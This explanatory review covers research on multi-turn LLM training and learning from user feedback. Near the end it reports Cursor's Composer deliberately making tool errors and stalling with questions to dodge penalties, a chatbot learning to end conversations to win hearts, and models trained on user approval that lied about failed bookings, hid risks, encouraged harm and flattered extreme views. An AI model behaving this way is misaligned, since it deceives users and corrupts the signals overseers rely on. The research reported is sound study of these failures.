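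Nobody told the models that more details were coming. When the details were split across turns, the models could attempt an answer at every turn, and only the best attempt counted, which should have helped them.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), models kept 95% of their full-request performance when the pieces came as a list, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces came one at a time, performance fell by 39% on average. A figure caption in the paper's first version gives 35%, but the results table averages 39%. The losses varied by task. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 in maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

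In a smaller test with two models, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Translation scores, however, didn't drop when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, because each new piece adds to the answer without changing what the model has already written. A trip plan is more like the database queries, since a budget mentioned in the third message can change the town, the hotel and the length of the stay.

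### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues also asked whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less reliable. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on the same request, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

On the four of the six tasks that are pass-or-fail, these measures tend to count any loss as unreliability. If a model used to solve a problem ten times out of ten and now solves it only twice, its 90th percentile is still 100, so its ability looks unchanged. But the result does mean that models can still solve most of the split problems some of the time. This helps training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces.

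The conversations suggest several causes. Models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then built on their own wrong answers. They also focused most on the first and last turns. Performance fell about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer, which gave them more opportunity to make assumptions.

Repeating the user's details helped only partly, as these averages over four tasks show:

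| Form of the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, with each message repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Split, with a final message repeating every piece | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the model ends up with the same information as in the second row but scores 14 to 18 points lower. The difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies.

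In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of those replies. They replaced every earlier model reply in finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. On pass-or-fail tasks, this fixed 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Across all six tasks, the average gain was only 2.7 points. Tool calls improved by 22 points, while code got 13 points worse, perhaps because earlier drafts contained work the model could reuse.

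### Models from 2026

Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a repeat of the test by Laban's team, in which the average loss in accuracy was 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues measured gaps of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. These figures can't be compared with the 39%, because they are in points rather than percentages and the team scored only the final answer. The study also included GPT-4o, one of the original fifteen models, which lost 19.3 points, so GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is about 29% smaller than GPT-4o's.

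*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split up questions for models that retrieve documents before answering, and most of these models also became less accurate. At least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the loss isn't inevitable.

### Rewriting the request

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they misunderstand the user. In their account, a model trained to be helpful guesses what a typical user would want, then mistakes the user's next fragment, meant as a correction, for approval of the guess. They left the assistant unchanged and put a second model, a mediator, in front of it. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer.

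On the four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 48.5 with split requests, 72.6 with the mediator and just over 90 with full requests. Across the three models tested, the mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the score lost by splitting requests. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, while the mediator raised it to 73.9.

The mediator had guidance that the summary lacked. For each task, the team paired five failed conversations with the original full requests and had a model work out rules for turning the conversations into the requests. One rule for maths is to collect every number the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies. The same splitting procedure produced all the simulated users, so the rules may work less well with real people.

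Liu, Zhu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap by themselves, because users leave out information about what they want. Users do leave out information early in a conversation, but by the end of these tests they have revealed every piece, and models do well when given the same pieces in a list.

A developer can therefore recover over half the loss without retraining, as long as the user has stated the details somewhere. If the user never mentions a budget, the mediator can only leave it out or guess. Training a model to ask clarifying questions is meant for such cases.

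### Retraining on split requests

Retraining has recovered more of the loss than rewriting, at least for small models on maths. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, start from the fact that a model already answers well when it sees all the pieces at once, so it can act as its own teacher. Their method has two stages:

1. The model imitates conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for a specific missing detail, until it has everything.
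2. The model holds split conversations and writes its own replies. Training then moves its final answer towards the answer that the original model gives to the listed version.

They tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On maths, training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap between scores on listed and split requests. Llama 3.1 8B's score on split requests rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its 71.5% on listed requests before training. With a little extra training on each new task, most of the improvement carried over to database queries and tool calls. The four fixes that needed no training, such as instructing the model to wait for more information, did much worse.

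The second stage trains only the final answer. Earlier replies get no credit for what they led to, so this is single-turn training on conversations that the model wrote itself. The first stage alone brought Llama 3.1 8B to 55.6%. Adding the second stage brought it to 60.0% with ready-made replies in the earlier turns, and to 71.7% with the model's own replies. REFUEL also gained from training on the policy's own conversation histories.

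The test favors a model that waits for more details before answering, because the simulated user always supplies all of them eventually and, in the main experiment, never changes their mind. Real users may stop after two messages and expect a plan.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on complete problems may add to the difficulty. *ICPO* (2026) reports that it makes models overconfident, so they answer vague requests as if nothing were missing. Adding vague requests to the training data and adjusting the reward for them improved multi-turn results by 75% on average. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) trains models on entire simulated conversations, rewarding them for correct answers and for holding back from answering. Chen and colleagues showed that a developer can close most of the gap without this kind of training, but they didn't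 compare it with their method, so their results don't show which works better.

### Problems stated in full

Many conversations continue only because the first answer was wrong. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, a study from Tencent, call a task a complete-information task if:

H(X | last answer, feedback) ≈ H(X | whole conversation)

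H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and X is the correct answer. The condition means that the earlier turns contain almost no useful information beyond the fact that the model's last answer was wrong. A school maths problem meets this condition because the model can start again, but planning a trip doesn't if the user mentioned their budget three messages ago.

The team trained Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One version got a single attempt at each problem. The others got several, and after each wrong answer they received the same message, which told them that the answer was incorrect or badly formatted and that they should reflect and try again. Liu, Song and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding these longer conversations:

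- Every reply gets a reward of 1 if the last answer is correct.
- Only the last reply gets that reward, since all the earlier ones were wrong.
- Every reply gets a reward that shrinks with the number of attempts, t, according to 1/log₂(t + 1). Success on the first attempt earns 1, on the second 0.63 and on the third 0.5.

They tested all the models in two ways. Pass@8 is the share of problems for which at least one of eight separate answers is correct. Eight-turn accuracy is the share that the model solves within eight attempts in one conversation, where it receives the fixed message after each mistake.

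Over eight turns, the model trained on single attempts did about as well as the models trained over several turns. The multi-turn models did worse on separate answers. The first two rewards don't favor answering correctly right away, because a correct fourth attempt gets the same reward as a correct first one. The shrinking reward does favor early correct answers, and the separate answers of models trained with it declined less.

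### Separate attempts and successive attempts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, first presented as *Let's Try Again*. They used PPO to train the same 3-billion-parameter model on harder maths problems, and responded to wrong answers with little more than "try again". They report a success rate up to 14% higher than with single-turn training.

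Liu, Song and colleagues object that this figure compares two different measures. The single-turn model gave five separate answers (Pass@5), while the multi-turn model had five successive attempts and knew that the earlier ones had failed. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, then:

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

K-turn accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

Here p₁ is the chance of success on the first attempt, p₂ the chance on the second after one failure, and so on. Suppose a model guesses at a question with four options. Four independent guesses include the right answer 68% of the time. If the model makes its guesses in succession and never repeats one, four guesses always include the right answer, although this requires no more knowledge of the subject. A model that keeps repeating its first answer stays at 25%.

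Single-turn training seems to encourage that kind of repetition. The single-turn model of Liu, Wang and colleagues gave the same answer all five times on about 70% of the problems it failed. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two independent attempts will match 82% of the time.

The objection is fair to the 14% figure, but the same paper also compares the models on equal terms. The table gives success rates within five turns for Qwen2.5 3B:

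| Test | Untrained | Single-turn training | Training with up to five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems like those in training | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K | 68.0% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| TheoremQA, university-level problems | 28.3% | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |

Multi-turn training still performs better. The MMLU gain is the least convincing, because MMLU questions have four options and a model can improve a lot just by not repeating a wrong answer. Avoiding repeats can't explain much of the gain on open-ended maths problems, which have too many possible wrong answers to eliminate.

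The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. On GSM8K, the only test they share, Liu, Wang and colleagues found a gain of just 2.3 points. The single-turn model already solved 93% of the problems, which left little room for improvement, and the gains were larger on harder tests.

But first attempts improved with multi-turn training in the earlier study and got worse in the Tencent one. The reward may be part of the reason. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed one that halves with every extra attempt and penalises repeated answers, which gives the model a stronger incentive to get the first attempt right than any of the Tencent rewards do.

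The Tencent measurements also have a problem, because the team tested its models at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's choices. Eight separate answers to the same problem would then be almost identical, and Pass@8 would measure little more than the first answer. The single-turn model scored similarly on both measures, so the retries probably did almost nothing for it. The multi-turn models started lower and caught up over eight turns, which suggests that they had learned to use the retries, though they only reached the single-turn model's level.

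### Feedback that says what is wrong

The Tencent result is reasonable evidence that a developer training a small model on easy maths problems shouldn't expect much from multi-turn training. It covers one model, one dataset and a message that carries almost no information. Liu, Song and colleagues also argue that most multi-turn reasoning involves complete information, but their experiment can't show this. The split requests don't fit that description, because the model needs details from several earlier messages.

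More informative feedback could also change the result for problems stated in full. A complaint about the hotel's price rules out many trip plans, whereas "try again" rules out only one. Error messages do something similar for code. Ding and colleagues trained maths agents that could run code and read the output, but every version learned over several turns, so the experiment doesn't show what single-turn training would have achieved. A fair test would train one copy of a model on first attempts and another on several attempts with error messages, then test both with the same messages and number of attempts.

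## Can users' own replies stand in for annotators' labels?

Users' replies can partly replace annotators' labels. Models usually improve when developers train them on these replies, but most of the gains are small, and one of the largest depended on using a reward model to filter out bad examples.

Suppose a user asks what photosynthesis is and answers the model's explanation with "no, shorter, and for a child". Unlike a preference label, this reply identifies two faults and what the user wants instead. The user knows what the explanation is for, and the developer doesn't have to pay anyone to write the reply.

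Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the extra detail is worth. They started with good answers to difficult questions and had a model plant one error in each, such as swapping a cause and its effect. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of feedback. The table gives the share of errors they fixed:

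| What the model knew | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model gained 10 points from feedback that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs down conveys, and another 21 from feedback on how to fix it. This feedback was more reliable than a real user's, because the model that planted each error also wrote the comment on it.

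### From asking for comments to reading conversations

Early systems asked users for written feedback. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its conversation partner was. When the estimate was low, the chatbot asked what it should have said, and it was later trained on the answers. In 2022 and 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had people comment on a model's summaries, had a model revise the summaries using the comments, and fine-tuned on the revisions. Meta's JUICER (2022) and BlenderBot 3x (2023) projects trained chatbots on users' ratings and optional comments.

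Asking for comments interrupts the conversation, so newer methods use feedback that users give anyway. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real chats with OpenAI's models. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in the chat. Another 27% repeated an earlier request with feedback, 5% repeated one without feedback, and just over 1% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages contained feedback on an earlier attempt, though few conversations last that long.

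Automatic sorting makes many mistakes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini. Only 61% of the messages the model marked as feedback were feedback, and the model found just 36% of the feedback in the conversations. The WildChat percentages come from GPT-4o, a stronger model that had different categories to choose from, so they may be more accurate, but they are still estimates.

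### Rewriting the reply that the user rejected

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, turned users' follow-ups into preference pairs. They call the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The first version has four steps:

1. A model summarises each user's past conversations as a short description of their preferences, called a persona.
2. When a user has asked for a change, the model rewrites its earlier reply to make that change.
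3. A reward model discards rewrites that score lower than the original, and a further filter removes other poor examples.
4. DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite, given the persona and the conversation before the complaint.

In the last step, the policy doesn't see the complaint, so it has to learn to write the better reply the first time. The persona makes this more reasonable, because an explanation of photosynthesis written for a child is a sensible default for a primary school teacher who always wants one, but not for a botanist.

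The second version covers requests that drew no feedback. The policy generates 64 replies to each request, and a reward model scores them given the user's persona. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. Here the user's earlier messages affect training only through the persona.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat users' messages. To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, it had Llama regenerate the assistant's side of each conversation. The users had been responding to ChatGPT, so some of their complaints may not fit Llama's replies.

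For the test, OpenAI's o3 read the history of each of 100 users and compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's originals. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a general test of single requests with no user history. The table gives win rates:

| Training | Suits this user | Follows the request | Overall | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 34.7% |
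| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Writing new replies without looking at the feedback raised the overall win rate by 13.8 points. Using the users' feedback added another 5.7 points, less than a third of the total improvement. On AlpacaEval, it added only half a point. The users' comments seem to have helped the model serve people like them but had little effect on requests in general.

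Ten people also judged 50 replies each and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They judged on behalf of other users and didn't compare RLHI with the versions that ignored the feedback.

The filters mattered more than the comments. Training on the rewrites improved the overall win rate by 2.5 points without the filters and by 23.4 points with them, though the larger gain was measured with the persona also available at test time. The method still relies on older preference labels through its reward model.

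It also needs many different users. Conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten people.

Jin and colleagues also tried the rewriting method on maths, with simulated users who pointed to a faulty step but didn't correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They don't report a version that rewrote the solutions without those hints, so the gain could come partly from practice at rewriting.

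### Training on the next message itself

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs no rewrite, reward model or preference pair. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compare how the model wrote its reply with how it would have written had it known what the user was about to say:

1. Take a conversation x, the model's reply y and the user's next message o.
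2. Add o to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. Calculate how likely the model would be to write each token of the original reply, with and without o in the prompt.
4. Make the tokens that o favours more likely and the others less likely.

The training signal for the token yᵢ is:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes but adds a short sentence, and the user complains. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra token from 0.5 to 0.05. The signal for that token is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If the probability of "yes" doesn't change, its signal is zero. A preference label would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct part.

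The model must be told to use the user's message as guidance. If it treated a complaint that a reply was too long only as evidence about that reply, it would infer that the reply was more likely to be long, and training on that inference would make replies longer. The method works only if the model reads the complaint as a request for something different, so it depends on the model already being good at following feedback.

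The next message can also contain facts the model couldn't have known. For example, a user might answer a trip plan with "that's twice what I can spend". If the model had seen that message before writing the plan, it would have written a cheaper one. Training then makes cheap plans more likely, even for people with plenty of money. It probably won't teach the model to ask about the budget, because a model that has already seen the budget doesn't need to ask.

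Kleine Buening and colleagues trained mainly on WildFeedback, about 3% of WildChat selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. Roughly 6,000 of its 20,000 conversations had no follow-up at all. The other 14,000 supplied about 50,000 replies with a next message. The team also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat. Qwen3 8B scored as follows:

| Test | Untrained | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
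|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations raised scores on every test, but by at most 2.6 points. With random conversations, the gains were smaller, and maths and coding scores fell slightly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on maths and coding. When that model simply imitated the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score halved, so the improvement didn't come from copying them.

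Adapting to one person was much faster, at least in simulation. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the updated model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. It also adapted when the user's taste reversed. Real users comment on far fewer replies than the simulated user did, and they are less consistent.

### Corrections and personal requests

The two requests in "no, shorter, and for a child" may need different treatment. If the user originally asked for two sentences on photosynthesis and got ten, "shorter" is a correction that applies to anyone who made that request. "For a child" is a new requirement that most people asking about photosynthesis don't share.

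*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT, a method based on this distinction. The model splits each follow-up into separate points and sorts them into corrections, optional refinements and points it shouldn't learn from, such as a change of subject. For Qwen3 8B, only 19% of the points in real users' feedback were corrections, while 43% were refinements and 38% were unusable.

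SLIFT then trains two small sets of additional weights. The first learns from the corrections, using a version of the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and writes the reply. The second learns from the refinements. It reads the request and the reply, and either leaves the reply alone or suggests a change. It alters under 20% of replies on every test.

On MemoryBench, a test with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, applied to whole messages, raised it only to 49.6, and DPO lowered it to 47.8. With a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, SLIFT scored 53.2, while all three methods that trained on undivided feedback did slightly worse than no training. SLIFT scored about 2 points lower when corrections and refinements went through the same set of weights.

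Gains from real feedback were smaller. The Ministral model improved by 3.8 points on IFEval, 2.5 on AlpacaEval and about 1 on new requests from real users. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first piece of feedback on a task was relevant, specific and clear about what to change. It passed 97% of the simulated feedback but only 50% of the real. The gap hardly narrowed when they compared similar kinds of task, so results from simulated users probably overstate the gains a developer would get from real ones.

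### When using the feedback made models worse

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that someone complained. They took conversations in which a user was dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, write new replies to the original requests. In one version it saw the complaint, and in the other it didn't. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate 20,000 of these replies. The table shows the results with WildChat data:

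| Replies used in training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores on the 80 short dialogues of MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. It lowered Mistral's WildBench score by 20 points. With conversations from LMSYS, where people try out and compare chatbots, using the complaint again lowered both models' WildBench scores. On MT-Bench, it raised Vicuna's score and made no difference to Mistral's.

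One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model trained on replies that satisfy unstated wishes may learn to depart from clear instructions. For example, a model that has learned to answer a plain question about photosynthesis as if the user had added "for a child" will do worse when the user specifies a reader.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the judges. As well as planting errors, they collected 1,000 real complaints and had the same two models revise the replies. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% when it saw it. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 26% and 53%.

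They then selected the cases where only the revision written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. For real complaints, it chose the revision that fixed the problem only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions and 54% when Qwen did. For planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. In the other cases, it called a tie or preferred the revision that was still wrong. Revisions written without feedback contained more changes of style, which may have led the judge to favour them.

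The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. Human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed a planted error (kappa = 0.81), but poorly with the verdicts on real complaints (kappa = 0.24). The automatic check also looked at whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models and measured whether feedback helps to repair the reply it refers to. Liu and colleagues measured whether training on repaired replies helps with other people's requests. Feedback could easily help to repair a reply without making that reply useful for training, especially since Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected personal taste, about half of the total, and Liu and colleagues kept them.

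GPT-4 judged both WildBench and MT-Bench with the same instructions, and on MT-Bench it mostly gave higher scores to the models trained with feedback. A general bias against those models' replies would have lowered their scores on both benchmarks, though biased judging could still explain part of the WildBench result.

A bias that gets worse on hard questions would fit better, and some evidence points to one. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 88% of the time for planted errors it could fix unaided, and 72% of the time for those it could fix only with feedback. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on complaints that apply to everyone and have relevant experts judge its answers to difficult new requests.

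### Silent users and careless ones

Most chatbot replies get no reaction that a developer can interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its replies. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts and counted every reply without one as a negative example, which treats a satisfied user who says nothing the same as an angry one.

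They used this reward model alongside others for helpfulness and safety, and tested each resulting version on at least a million requests from live users. Giving the hearts a small weight increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The model's helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on annotators' labels, fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

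Users often give a heart as they leave, and the trained models learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with the larger weight, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. People rarely put a heart on a question, so a trip planner trained this way might stop asking about the budget.

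The people who give feedback differ from one product to another. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and training on them made the chatbot more cheerful. By contrast, Jin and colleagues estimated that 84.5% of WildChat users preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual one. Praise can also come from people a developer doesn't want to please. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue.

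Some users who do give feedback click without reading. Employers can check paid annotators' work, but a chat product can't ask users to repeat a judgement. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one reply from a strong model and one from a weaker model, then estimating each user's attentiveness from how often they pick the stronger one:

P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

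Here μ is how often careful judges prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for a careful judge. If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user will pick the stronger model in about 45 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an η of 0.2 will pick it in about 29. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices. The developer drops the labels from the least attentive users.

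In a simulation with 400 users, dropping the bottom fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 points, despite leaving less data. When both replies came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and the method couldn't identify careless users. The method also assumes that careful users agree, on average, about which model is better. A user who consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would look inattentive, and dropping that user would remove an honest minority view from the data.

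Messages also raise privacy problems that labels on prepared requests mostly avoid. People write to chatbots about their health and their work, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on such conversations may leak them. A persona is especially sensitive because it summarises a person's whole history. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so the data is usable but covers only people who accepted those terms. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent, and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

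### Retraining every few hours

The coding tool Cursor has retrained models on live use in cycles of a few hours. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

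0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Silence is easier to interpret here than in a chat, because the programmer either accepts the suggestion or keeps typing.

Releasing a new version and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

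In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. They prefer real users to simulated ones because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. The short cycle also keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy.

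In tests on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Replies were also 10.3% faster, which alone may have pleased users. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't compare this training with paid labelling, so its figures show only that the loop can produce modest gains in a product where user behaviour is easy to measure.

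Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model used a software tool incorrectly, so Composer began making such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies that edited any code fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. A trip planner with the same incentive could learn to keep asking about the budget, dates and food without ever proposing a plan.

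## Does multi-turn training encourage models to influence the people who rate them?

Cursor's Composer avoided bad scores by putting off risky edits. A chat model's score may come from the person it is talking to, so multi-turn training can also reward the model for changing what that person wants or believes. But the best-documented harm so far comes from training on users' approval, which can reward flattery even when the score covers a single reply.

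### How a later rating becomes worth changing

In single-turn training, nothing that happens after a reply affects its score. If the trip planner's reply leaves the user keener on package holidays, training neither encourages nor discourages that effect.

In multi-turn training, the first reply also gets credit for later turns. Suppose a user wants a walking trip, which is harder to plan well than a package holiday. A model that starts by talking the user into a package holiday can then write a plan that the user rates highly. Training makes that opening more likely, just as it makes a useful question about budget more likely, because both lead to higher scores later. This can happen without the model intending to influence the user. The scores alone don't show whether the plan got better or the user came to want something else.

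Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the argument in mathematical form. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Theirs has a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the model can change both the situation, s, and θ. If people rate each step as they feel at the time, training maximises:

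R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

The first action, a₀, affects θ₁ and every later θ, so it helps to determine which reward function scores the actions that follow.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total reward of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

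Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and can change irreversibly from one to the other. If the system's average long-run score after the change is higher than any it could get without the change, then causing the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. It would protect Bob if he started as a sceptic, but if he was already a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would try to keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that went by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

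The team compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Ruling out all influence wouldn't work either, because a tutor or therapy chatbot is supposed to change how people think.

### Short horizons have their own problems

Single-turn training removes the reward for changing what users will want later, but it still rewards a model for swaying them before they rate its reply. If Bob gives his first rating after the conspiracy theory has converted him, he rates it at +100, so even training with a horizon of one step rewards converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this case, because annotators read replies before judging them. A model can win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative, or hiding information.

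A longer horizon can also make bad influence less rewarding. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust a site less, and that loss of trust lowers a system's score only if the system is scored over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

Suppose the trip planner's booking tool fails. If the planner admits this, the user rates the reply 3 out of 10, then rates the next one 8 when the planner finds another hotel. If the planner claims that the booking went through, the user rates the reply 8, then rates the next one 0 when no confirmation arrives. Scoring one reply at a time favours the lie by 8 to 3, but adding the scores from both turns favours honesty by 11 to 8. If the user finds out only at the hotel desk, after the conversation has ended, both of the dishonest planner's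 replies are rated 8, and both methods favour the lie.

### What models learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on user approval. They had Llama 3 8B, which was already safety-trained, talk to simulated users who responded with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They updated the model over several rounds using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method similar to DPO that learns from individual responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs of responses.

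| Setting | Turns | What the simulated users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Help with a booking | 2 | Not hearing about an error | To lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
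| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

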